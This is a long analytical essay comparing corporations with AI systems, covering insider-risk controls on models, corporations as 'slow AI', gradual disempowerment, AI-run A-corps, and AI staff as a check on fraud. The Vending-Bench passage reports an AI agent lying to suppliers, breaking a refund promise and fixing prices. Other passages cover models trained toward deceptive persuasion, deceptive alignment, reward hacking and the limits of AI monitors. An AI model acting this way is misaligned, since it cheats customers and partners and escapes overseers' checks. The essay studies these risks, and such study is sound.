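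Nadella's central idea is to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, makes the same point about people, noting that being brilliant does not give an analyst signing rights on the treasury account. Nadella repeated the proposal in Sydney in November, saying that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

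*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella set out seven rules, including the emergency brake and the advice to "trust the model the least". He also called for tamper-proof logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures, according to Free Press Journal's *Assume AI Models Are Compromised*.

Nadella writes that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or parameters. He insists that models should show their reasoning, but admits this is unreliable because developers do not yet know how to make models' outputs consistently faithful. He supports using models to check one another, but warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque model watching another. The controls on what a model can access and do must therefore sit outside the model, where it cannot alter them.

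Nadella's proposal borrows only part of how companies manage people. Companies limit an employee's access, but they also rely on her fear of dismissal or prison and on her having some conscience. Nadella keeps the limits, which work regardless of the agent's goals, and explicitly sets alignment aside. This makes his approach usable now, but its protection depends on the company knowing which permissions are dangerous, and even permission to send emails can let an agent do considerable harm.

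Access controls also protect the company that uses the model more than they protect the public. Volkswagen's engineers had permission to write the emissions software, so access controls would not have stopped them. Microsoft has a commercial interest, since it sells software for managing the identities of AI agents. That is a reason to examine the details, but the basic principle dates from the 1970s and does not depend on Microsoft's products.

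### Trying an alignment plan on a company

Some people have also suggested applying AI alignment methods to companies. One writer proposed, in an essay on an online AI safety forum, that anyone with a plan for aligning AI should ask how it would work on a company. The writer regarded companies as a very weak form of superintelligence that already exists, and argued that a good plan should include a way to run a company without its values drifting.

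The proposal was aimed mainly at iterated amplification, a method developed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A person works with several AI assistants to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. Developers train a new model to imitate the whole team, then use copies of that model as the next assistants. Hiring staff also extends what one person can do, so a company is arguably a special case of the method. Both depend on a supervisor getting good work from assistants she cannot fully check.

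The essay's toy model shows how the assistants' incentives can go wrong. An executive owns 1 percent of a company, worth $100 million in this version. She can spend her time either making the company more valuable or taking shares from a colleague, which damages the company.

| What she does | Her stake | Company's value | Her shares are worth | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $100m | $1,000,000 | – |
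| Raises the company's value by 1% | 1% | $101m | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |
| Takes a rival's 1%, destroying 1% of the value | 2% | $99m | $1,980,000 | $980,000 |
| Raises the company's value by 5% | 1% | $105m | $1,050,000 | $50,000 |
| Takes another 0.1%, destroying 5% of the value | 1.1% | $95m | $1,045,000 | $45,000 |

In the first pair of choices, creating value earns her 0.01 percent of the company's original worth, while the grab earns her 0.98 percent. She would profit from doubling her stake even if it destroyed almost half the company, because the other shareholders bear nearly all of the loss. In the second pair, creating value earns her slightly more than the grab, which brings her little and does more damage.

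If her stake is *s*, and she takes a further *x* by destroying a fraction *y* of the company, her gain as a share of the original value is:

(*s* + *x*)(1 − *y*) − *s*

The formula also shows why a large stake helps. An executive who owned half the company would gain $500,000 by raising its value by 1 percent, but only $490,000 by taking another 1 percent of the company at the same cost as before. This is Jensen and Meckling's reasoning about the manager who sells shares, applied to rivalry within the company.

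The model leaves out punishment, and the result depends on how likely investors are to notice a grab and how they would respond. The writer did not know which numbers were realistic, or whether executives who create value would win promotion over those who seize it.

Two other cases in the essay concern what a supervisor can check. In the first, engineers at a social network might build a tool that finds the most clickable posts, because clicks are the measure they have. A senior executive who cares about the whole company could study users and learn, without understanding the code, that fairly clickable posts make the service better while the most clickable ones make it worse. In the second case, an ethics researcher reports that another team's product does harm. The executive may be unable to tell whether the researcher has found a real fault or is attacking a weak team to win credit, and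 she may not know what a better product would cost.

Commenters on the essay objected that many alignment methods rely on things no company can do to its staff, such as writing a goal directly into the agent, reading its thoughts or duplicating it. The failure of those methods on a company would therefore be weak evidence about whether they work on AI. One commenter noted that it is trivial to build a chip that adds numbers correctly, but much harder to get people to add honestly when they care about the answer.

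Another objection was that picturing an AI as a group of people leads to mistakes. People get bored, while a trained model may fail because it learned too narrowly from its examples. Two different AI designs could also correspond to the same arrangement of people and still behave differently, so the analogy must be wrong about at least one of them. The commenter made an exception for systems trained to imitate people, including those built with the essay's main method.

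The writer defended a narrower claim in reply. Many AI designs have no counterpart in a company, and solving AI alignment need not solve the problem of corporate incentives. But some designs contain parts whose workings nobody can see and that may develop their own aims. The writer compared such a part to an employee who destroys documentation so that the company cannot do without him. Companies have long dealt with such employees, and researchers could look to that experience for ideas.

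The reply drops the suggestion that a general solution for AI should also work on companies, and the objections justify dropping it. The narrower claim has become more useful as developers build teams of AI agents that divide work and report to one another much as employees do. A plan that depends on copying or retraining the agent may work for AI even though it would fail in a company. But if a plan depends on one part of the system honestly checking another, its designer should be able to explain why AI agents would do that more reliably than a company's employees.

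## Are companies evidence about what superintelligent AI would do?

The essay that called companies a weak form of superintelligence used them to test plans for AI. Other writers have used them to predict what AI will do. "Superintelligence" usually means a mind that greatly outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, and nobody has yet built one to study. But for centuries, large companies have done things that no single person could do. Some people conclude from their record that powerful AI will be dangerous, and others that it will be manageable. A third group thinks the companies themselves deserve the worry that people direct at AI.

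### Slow AI

Much of the comparison starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI runs a factory with the single goal of making paperclips. It takes over the world's resources to make more of them and comes to treat people as an obstacle. Stross (2017) argued that such "paperclip maximizers" already exist as the "very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". Whether a company makes beer or sells insurance, it needs revenue, because otherwise it will go bust or a rival will take it over. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as money or power.

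Stross's main example was the car industry and the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. These industries shaped cities and laws to suit cars, and road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year. He also credited regulation with making cars much safer, for instance through seat belts and crumple zones.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar comparison in a BuzzFeed essay the same month. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses of future* (2022) reproduces the essay's opening, which discusses Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that seems harmless until it starts to redesign itself. Chiang thought technology executives feared such a machine because it behaved like their own companies. He wrote that they had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary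 sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017).

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) about keeping control of AI, applied the idea to a whole industry. In remarks published by the NZ Herald, he described the fossil fuel industry as a machine with human components and a fixed objective, profit, and said that it had "outwitted the rest of the human race". O'Reilly explained that the people in charge do not stop such a machine because companies pay executives and directors partly in stock options, which gives them the same reward function as the company they are supposed to restrain.

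### What companies can do that people cannot

How much companies can tell us about superintelligence depends on how closely they resemble one. Bostrom distinguished three kinds.

| Kind | What it means | How companies compare |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | It thinks as a person does, but much faster | Their staff think at human speed |
| Collective | Many smaller minds together vastly outperform any existing group | They are among the best existing groups |
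| Quality | It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot | They rarely exceed their best people |

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, concludes that companies come closest to collective superintelligence. One company can engineer all the components of a phone, and another can run thousands of coffee shops at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity, which Einstein managed largely alone.

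Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes work that people can split up from work that they cannot. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because different people can work on different parts. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have picked its strongest player, but thousands of colleagues would have added little, and it would probably have lost to the world champion. In a real chess match, Garry Kasparov beat a team from the rest of the world that cooperated over the internet.

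Arbital argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, so companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and sometimes worse than their chief executive. Outsiders can often see a better plan than the company's, and its share price may fall as soon as it announces a foolish one. Companies could improve their forecasts by running internal prediction markets, where staff bet on outcomes, but very few do, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Arbital does not measure how often these general observations hold.

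Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, used a simple model to show why adding people helps less and less. Everyone suggests an idea and the company picks the best. In a version of the model where ideas have an average quality of 100, and about two-thirds of them fall between 90 and 110, the results are:

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 115 |
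| 100 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 132 |

Even this is too generous to companies, because it assumes that people's ideas are independent, when colleagues often think alike, and that managers always recognise the best idea. Miles's example of an idea that people would have rejected is a move the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. A company playing Go would probably have rejected the move if an employee had suggested it.

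### Do badly behaved companies predict badly behaved AI?

Some people cite companies as evidence against the hope that a very intelligent AI would be benevolent of its own accord. Volkswagen and the tobacco companies were more capable than any individual, and most of their employees presumably wanted to treat others decently, yet the companies did great harm. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that Facebook's staff know people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI might likewise understand what people want without caring about it.

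Volkswagen and the tobacco companies are enough to refute the claim that capability always brings good behaviour, because one counterexample is enough. They are much weaker evidence for a forecast about superintelligent AI. People choose them as examples because they behaved badly, while many other companies do more good than harm, at least by Allcott and colleagues' estimates. Companies also have particular reasons to put profit first, including competition, executive pay and the threat of a takeover, so an AI would need to acquire a harmful goal in some other way.

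In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that engineers who give a machine a fixed objective can hardly ever state it completely outside a laboratory or a game. He would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to prevent people from switching it off, because it can learn about their preferences from their wish to do so. On this account, the trouble with the fossil fuel industry is a flaw in its objective, and a different kind of AI might not share that flaw.

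Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting at AI Impacts, doubts in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the errors in an AI's goals would have to be large. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction.) Grace compares learning human values to learning human faces. A person who writes down human values may leave out something essential, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. A program that has learned from many photographs hardly ever leaves out the nose. Founders and shareholders give a company a crude written goal, whereas developers can train an AI on a vast number of examples of what people approve of.

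She allows for one serious exception. A system that understood its situation might pretend to share its developers' goals until it was free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. Recent reward hacking also shows that a model can learn a lot about human values and still do whatever earned a high score. Neither problem depends on what companies do, and both are better evidence about AI than Volkswagen's conduct is.

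### Why companies have not taken over

Grace also uses companies against the argument that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. In her outline, that argument has three steps:

- superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals;
- their goals will probably be very bad by human standards;
- such systems would be able to take control of the future, quickly or gradually.

She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Companies pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things that no individual can. If the argument were sound, it would show that companies are about to ruin the world. Companies cause real problems, but people do not generally regard them as a threat to human survival, so the argument must be missing something.

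Grace anticipates the reply that people inside companies can restrain them, or that companies are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that proponents of the argument must then state those conditions and show that AI would be different. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

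Arbital describes many of the missing conditions. A company consists of people, who would refuse to take part in the worst acts. A board might conceivably end up pressing a button that turned everyone, including its own members, into paperclips, but hardly any company behaves like that. Employees' private interests also protect outsiders. Suppose that murdering a rival's chief executive would be worth $1 billion to a company. The manager who arranged it might hope for a $1 million bonus but would risk life in prison, while the shareholders collected most of the gain. Every company also has to deal with competitors, governments, customers and suppliers, whose people think as fast as its own and are often just as clever.

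These restraints have failed before. Tobacco executives sold a deadly product to strangers for decades, which did not require them to sacrifice themselves. Employees' willingness to refuse therefore protects them and people like them better than it protects outsiders. The powers surrounding a company matter at least as much. The East India Company, which had its own army and faced weaker restraints in India than at home, took control of people who had never agreed to it, though the British state was eventually strong enough to take over from it.

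The good record of companies thus comes largely from conditions around them, so it is weak evidence about a system that escaped those conditions. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* asks whether people can control an institution only by limiting how well it thinks, or whether some methods of control keep working as it becomes more intelligent. The example of companies offers little comfort if they are controllable mainly because they are slow and bad at strategy, but it offers more if courts, audits and competition would work just as well on a cleverer company.

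Stross found the record of regulating companies worrying. Regulators often come from the industry they supervise, since few other people understand it, and they often act too late. When the European Union required websites to warn users about cookies in 2011, companies already had other ways to track them. He expected the law to do even worse against real AI that changed faster than legislators could respond.

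### Which differences remain in 2026

Several of these writers described AI systems that did not yet exist. By late 2026 developers could copy AI agents and run them in large teams, so some of the differences can now be observed.

| Difference | Companies | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff think at human speed | Agents work much faster at many tasks |
| Copying | A new employee needs years of training | Another copy needs only computing power |
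| Coordination | Staff have rival aims and limited attention | Copies still ignore and misunderstand one another |
| Quality of ideas | Limited by what people can think of and recognise | Beyond human experts on some problems, uneven on others |
| Self-improvement | Companies cannot redesign their employees' brains | AI does a growing share of AI research |
| Members who can refuse | Every company has them | People still run the computers, but none carries out each step |
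| Legal standing | Companies own property and sign contracts | AI agents do neither in their own name |

Speed is probably the most important difference for anyone reassured by the comparison between companies and AI. Miles distinguished how much work a system completes in a given time from how quickly it responds. Posting a full disk moves more data than an old dial-up connection, but nothing arrives for days. Companies similarly do a great deal of work but react slowly, which is why governments can sometimes keep up with them. A team of AI agents can do a lot of work and also react quickly.

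Running many copies of an AI removes another limit, which is how much a single system can do. Grace argued in 2022 that one AI somewhat cleverer than a person would not outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, and recruiting the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not remove the need for that effort. But she also wrote that the total amount of machine thinking matters more than the cleverness of one machine, and developers can now increase that total by running more copies.

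The speculative essay *What fully automated firms will look like* takes this much further, though its writer was only 25 percent sure of the future it describes. Nobody can copy a successful company's people or culture, so such companies do not fill the economy with replicas of themselves. A company staffed by AI could copy its best engineer, or a whole team that had worked well together. The essay also predicts that copies of one AI chief executive could run every department, and that conflicts of interest within the company would disappear. Arbital similarly imagined an AI whose copies cooperate perfectly.

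Present AI systems fall well short of acting as one agent. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, agents built from the same model ignored one another's warnings and approved work that defeated another agent's aim. Copies with the same training may still fail to act together because each has a different job and different information. Better communication would make AI teams more useful, but also more like the single-minded system that Arbital describes, so fixing this fault could make another danger worse.

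As for the quality of ideas, Grace noted that an AI only slightly better than the best human mathematician could surpass all of humanity in mathematics by solving a problem that nobody else could. AI systems have since done this, proving conjectures that had defeated mathematicians for decades. But proofs are easier to check than business plans or political strategies, so success in mathematics does not establish that AI has the same advantage in those fields.

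Outside restraints have changed less. Several developers have models of similar strength, and AI agents depend on people for computers, electricity and permission to act. Grace points out that money, allies, trust and legal rights can matter as much as intelligence, and that AI agents have little of these unless people provide them. Companies have all four. In Arbital's most worrying case, by contrast, one developer gets two months ahead of its nearest rival, and its AI improves itself so quickly that the lead becomes decisive. AI already speeds up AI research, but nobody has seen an AI gain that kind of lead. The last difference Arbital lists, that a paperclip maximizer actually wants to kill everyone, is part of the thought experiment and so cannot be evidence for it.

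### Are companies the real danger?

In his essay comparing companies with AI, Chiang wanted people to worry less about superintelligent machines and more about the companies they had already built, according to *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech*. He found it ironic that people hoped to make AI friendly after failing to teach companies any ethics. In a passage quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he suggested that friendly AI was more fun to think about than regulating industry.

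Alexander accepts that companies and AI are both powerful non-human optimisers, but denies that the resemblance makes AI less dangerous. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also rejects the suggestion that technology executives were projecting their own faults onto machines. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the concern about AI outside Silicon Valley, and people's motives for believing something do not show whether it is true, just as Hollywood's misconduct has no bearing on the climate even though many of its stars campaign about global warming.

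Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to illustrate it. That defence works for most of the essay, but Chiang also argued that the idea of superintelligence was so vague that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who spent all its time on theorems. Another reader answered that a harmless theorem-prover in one laboratory would not stop a dangerous AI from appearing in another.

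Arbital calls it "derailing" to say that companies are the real danger unless someone has first shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely. That seems logically right, but Chiang's complaint about attention is fair, because legislators have limited time and the harm done by companies was already visible in 2017. How legislators should divide their time depends on how large and how likely each danger is and what they can do about it, none of which can be inferred from the similarity between companies and superintelligent AI.

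The choice is also partly false. One commenter on Alexander's post pointed out that the organisations most likely to build a very powerful AI were companies mainly seeking money, so making companies behave better might be one way to make AI safer.

### AI laboratories compared with misaligned AI

*Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, a forum post from early 2024, applies the comparison to "scaling labs", companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build ever larger AI models. It examines whether these companies have faults that safety researchers fear in AI.

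| Fault in an AI system | Proposed counterpart in a laboratory |
|---|---|
| It pursues a flawed goal | It has to attract users and investors |
| It seeks power | It raises huge sums, lobbies and races its rivals |
| Nobody can see how it works | It keeps secrets and has staff sign non-disclosure agreements |
| It deceives its overseers | OpenAI called its models' copying of text a rare bug |
| It resists correction | OpenAI's staff and investors reversed the board's dismissal of Altman |
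| It escapes its constraints | OpenAI quietly dropped a ban on military contracts |

If an AI system did all this, the post argued, its developers should shut it down and question every decision that led to it. The writer did not propose shutting down the laboratories, and thought that Anthropic took safety more seriously than the others. The writer wanted people in AI safety to be more willing to criticise the companies that employed many of them.

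An employee of Google DeepMind, who declared the conflict of interest, replied that most of the same accusations applied to individual safety researchers, who also want money and influence and do not tell the public everything. Taken literally, the standard would condemn the whole field. The writer agreed that the points applied to individuals but found them much less worrying there, because a researcher has far less money, talent and power than a laboratory, and a slightly wrong goal does more damage when a stronger system pursues it.

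The answer is reasonable, but if ordinary people have the same traits, much of the list does not show that a laboratory is misaligned, and the concern rests on how much power the laboratory has. Some of the parallels are also loose. OpenAI wrote its own ban on military contracts, so dropping it was a change of policy, perhaps a bad one, rather than an evasion of limits that somebody else had set, as it would be for an AI. Altman defeated the board with the open support of hundreds of employees and a large investor, whereas the fear about AI is that a system would resist people who agreed that it should stop.

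The parallel about secrecy is stronger, since outsiders have to judge a laboratory's safety largely from what it chooses to tell them. It is also the easiest parallel to act on. Outside testers who examined OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 found gaps that nobody could have seen from its public statements.

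## What changes when AI does a company's work?

Companies have so far needed employees to do the work, managers to make decisions and customers to buy the result. Anyone a company needs has some power over it. An employee can refuse an order or talk to a newspaper, and a customer can shop elsewhere. If AI takes over the work, people may lose much of this power, even if every AI system does exactly what its company asks.

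### Companies that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and called the outcome "gradual disempowerment". Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, contrasts it with older scenarios in which AI systems suddenly seize control. Here no AI has to rebel and nobody has to plan the change. Applied to companies, the argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper than people at most jobs. Companies that keep paying people lose business to those that do not, and employees lose the power to strike or refuse.
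2. Managers hand over decisions as well, because a company that takes two days to approve a price change cannot keep up with one that takes a second.
3. Wages become a smaller part of what everyone spends, so companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
4. Governments come to depend on AI companies for tax and growth, and have less reason to protect citizens from them.

Each step makes the others easier. For example, a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour is less likely to stop companies from replacing them.

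The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) modelled an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. He concludes that wages will approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and that labour's share of national income will fall towards zero as computing power grows.

Workers' share of income can fall even as their wages rise. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays $60 of it to workers, then grows until it produces $10,000 and pays them $120. The workers have twice as much money, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 1.2 percent. Companies would then have little to gain from pleasing people who live on wages.

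### Who would own the companies?

In that example, the other $9,880 goes to the owners of the computers and companies. Critics of the argument ask who those owners would be, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that they would be people. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may keep their pay low, and governments can tax those wages. On this reasoning, a small number of people will become extremely powerful, rather than everyone losing power.

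In the notes, the writer also questions why these people would give up control of their companies. If developers have solved alignment, a shareholder can ask a truthful AI whether a plan will make her lose control, and vote against it if so. Only a few dozen people may run the leading companies and governments, so they could coordinate more easily than the public. The writer guesses that a world where alignment is solved but all humans lose power is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

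Some economists make a different objection, based on comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time she could spend in court. By the same reasoning, people would still have work even if AI were better at everything.

Kulveit replied to both objections in a 2026 essay, *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. The lawyer needs a secretary because she cannot copy herself. A company that needs more typing can start another copy of an AI, so it will pay a person no more than that copy costs. Comparative advantage would still hold in theory, but the wage might be thousands of times lower than today's minimum wage. Dealing with a slow human worker could then be more trouble than the work is worth.

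Kulveit points out that a property right is often just a database entry, which matters only while a state is willing and able to enforce it. Owners could also keep their property but lose their judgment. He compares people dealing with much more capable AI to five-year-olds dealing with their parents, who can change what a child wants by choosing what to show her.

The reply on comparative advantage is strong, but the reply on ownership shows only that owners could lose control, not that they probably will. Shareholders already depend on managers who know more than they do, and they still receive large dividends. The comparison with children works only if the AI's aims differ from the owner's, which is the alignment problem the critics had assumed was solved.

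Concentrated ownership would still be bad for social alignment. In Hart and Zingales's Costco example, small shareholders were more willing to vote for the public good because each bore little of the cost. If a few people owned most of the economy, each would bear far more of the cost of protecting the public from harm.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the argument includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, and none in which people push back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Voters and unions afraid of job losses could block AI long before companies could do without human workers, and that conflict might itself be very disruptive.

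History generally supports him, but a strike works only while a company needs the strikers. That limit also weakens a suggestion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can wait and deal with the problem as it emerges. By then they would understand the problem better, but they might have less power to fix it.

### Obedient AI in a misaligned company

Obedient AI can cause harm even in a company that still employs people. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI perfectly aligned with its company can still lead to bad outcomes if the company's goals conflict with other people's. It proposes simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value, because improving only the AI makes a misaligned company better at pursuing the wrong goals.

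Their main example is a person who joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection with others. The recommendation system cannot observe connection, so it measures engagement, such as how long she scrolls. The company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. An evening spent scrolling alone can improve all three figures. The system may serve the company faithfully, and the company may serve its investors faithfully, but the information about what she wanted was already lost when the system measured engagement instead of connection.

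Edelman and colleagues blame part of this loss on how companies and AI developers represent values. One common method is to infer preferences from choices. But someone who puts her career before her friends may make the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. Another is to write values down, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution, and rely on the model to interpret them. The text can include reasons, but the method doesn't distinguish considered values from slogans.

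"Thick models of value" are a proposed way to give values a definite structure. Such a model would record why someone cares about something and how that relates to her other values, and distinguish values she endorses on reflection from habits or addictions. An assistant using one might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. It could then apply that reason to a question she had never considered.

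Its proponents say the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few existing implementations. Someone also has to decide what counts as an addiction, and a company that sells addictive products would want to influence that decision. The larger difficulty, which Alexander raised about Facebook, is that knowing what users value does not give a company a reason to act on it. Thick models would help a company that wants to serve its users, and might give regulators a better standard for judging one that does not.

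### Training a model to win customers

A company may get dishonesty without asking for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. ("Moloch" is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) They had two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell electronics, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about the news.

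In the sales task, a seller model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. Another AI model played twenty customers with different personalities, and for each one it wrote comments and chose the preferred pitch. El and Zou then trained the seller model on the pitch that most customers chose. In a second version, the seller model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The instructions required the models to stay truthful throughout.

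They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items for each job, and used another AI model to look for false or harmful statements. The table gives results for the second version. A gain of 5 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's 55 percent of the time.

| Task | Model | Gain | Type of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
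| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | Misrepresented product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | Misrepresented product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six rows. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention the material. In another, it reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

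The number of false social media posts by Qwen rose sharply, from about 17 to 49. The sales results are much weaker. Llama went from roughly 23 misleading pitches to 27, and in two of the three runs of the detector, the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. "Sales" here means how often simulated customers preferred a pitch, not actual purchases.

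El and Zou also tested the pitches on people, who preferred Llama's trained pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent, close to the result with simulated customers. When El and Zou replaced the simulated customers' personalities with facts such as age and income, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

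The experiment therefore shows only that training for popularity can make a model less honest. The simulated customers also could not discover that the watch case was not silicone. Real customers can return a product and warn others, so a company that trained its models on repeat purchases might get more honest pitches.

### Telling a model to make money

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers customers' emails, and its score is the money it has at the end. The agent does not learn from the score during the test, so any misconduct comes from its earlier training and its instructions.

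In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it persuaded its rivals to fix prices.

A human manager who did these things would violate Friedman's requirement to compete openly, without deception or fraud. But the instruction encouraged ruthlessness, and the model showed signs of knowing that it was in a simulation. It may have treated lying to a simulated supplier like bluffing in a card game. The simulation is better evidence of what a capable model can do when given only a profit goal than of how often it would cheat real customers. A company could reduce the risk by giving its agents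 fuller instructions, but a competitor might not do the same.

### Companies run by AI

If AI agents cheat customers while running a business, a court has to decide whom to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that punishing only the people behind the agents will not be enough. They imagine a law that holds only Walmart liable when one of its employees murders people. Walmart often could not have foreseen or prevented the crime, but the employee could have chosen not to commit it. They think the law needs a way to influence the AI agent directly.

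One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that people own and AI agents run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Existing law does not provide for this. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and an action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents.

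The certificate would let a court trace any official act to an identifiable owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Finding an AI agent with stable goals to punish is harder, because agents copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve this problem by organising themselves, for two reasons.

The first is incentives. An AI manager needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals may lose those resources, so it has reason to check its agents carefully. The second is selection. Some managers will choose agents badly, and their A-corps will waste their assets, lose to competitors and run out of computing power. The survivors will mostly be A-corps whose leading agents share a consistent set of goals. Such an A-corp would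 obey the law even if obeying it were not one of its agents' goals, because damages would take away resources it needs.

By this reasoning, A-corps would be easier to hold to account, but their goals would not necessarily be good. Selection removes A-corps that cannot keep their money, but a fraudulent one may keep its money very well. Suppose a fraud earns $10 million and the authorities detect one fraud in three, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for large American companies. The penalty must then exceed $30 million to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If the A-corp owns only $20 million, its expected loss is less than $7 million, and a manager that cares only about resources would commit the fraud. Regulators could require more capital or insurance, but some harms would exceed any amount an A-corp could set aside.

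Consistent goals could also make a bad A-corp more dangerous, since it would avoid the poor coordination seen in Shen and colleagues' AI organisations. A-corps would give AI agents control over property. This weakens the best answer to concerns about gradual disempowerment, which is that people will still own everything. People would own the A-corps on paper, but they would have to rely on AI managers to learn what the companies were doing.

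The law professor Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses, because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent wrongdoing by AI agents and by the people who use them. Their reply is weaker if a ban could keep people in charge, but it is persuasive if AI agents will run businesses anyway, since an agent with a certificate and assets is easier to sue than an anonymous one.

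### AI staff as a check on companies

AI could also make companies behave better, because an AI employee doesn't need to protect its income or career. When some of Volkswagen's engineers objected to the defeat device, a supervisor overruled them and the others did the work. If all the available programmers had been AI agents trained to refuse illegal orders, the supervisor would have had no one to write the software.

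The protection depends on what the agents have in common. Suppose a fraud needs twenty engineers, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 percent

If twenty copies of one model all react alike, the chance that any of them reports is only 10 percent. But a developer that raised the model's chance of reporting to 99 percent would improve every company that used it. Replacing employees with AI therefore makes a company's honesty depend heavily on the choices of one developer.

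AI developers already refuse some business. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material through its paid service, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no such barrier to training for sales or social media. A company can avoid a developer's restrictions by downloading a model and training it itself, as El and Zou did with Qwen and Llama. Refusal is therefore a stronger safeguard when the best models are available only from a few careful developers, but that situation would also give those developers great power over other companies. An agent that refuses only illegal orders will still carry out orders that are harmful but legal, such as lobbying against a warning label.

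Cheaper monitoring may help even if the agents are no more honest. For example, a bank could use an AI system to review every conversation at its branches instead of only counting new accounts. It could then reward good advice as well as sales, which would ease the problem in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

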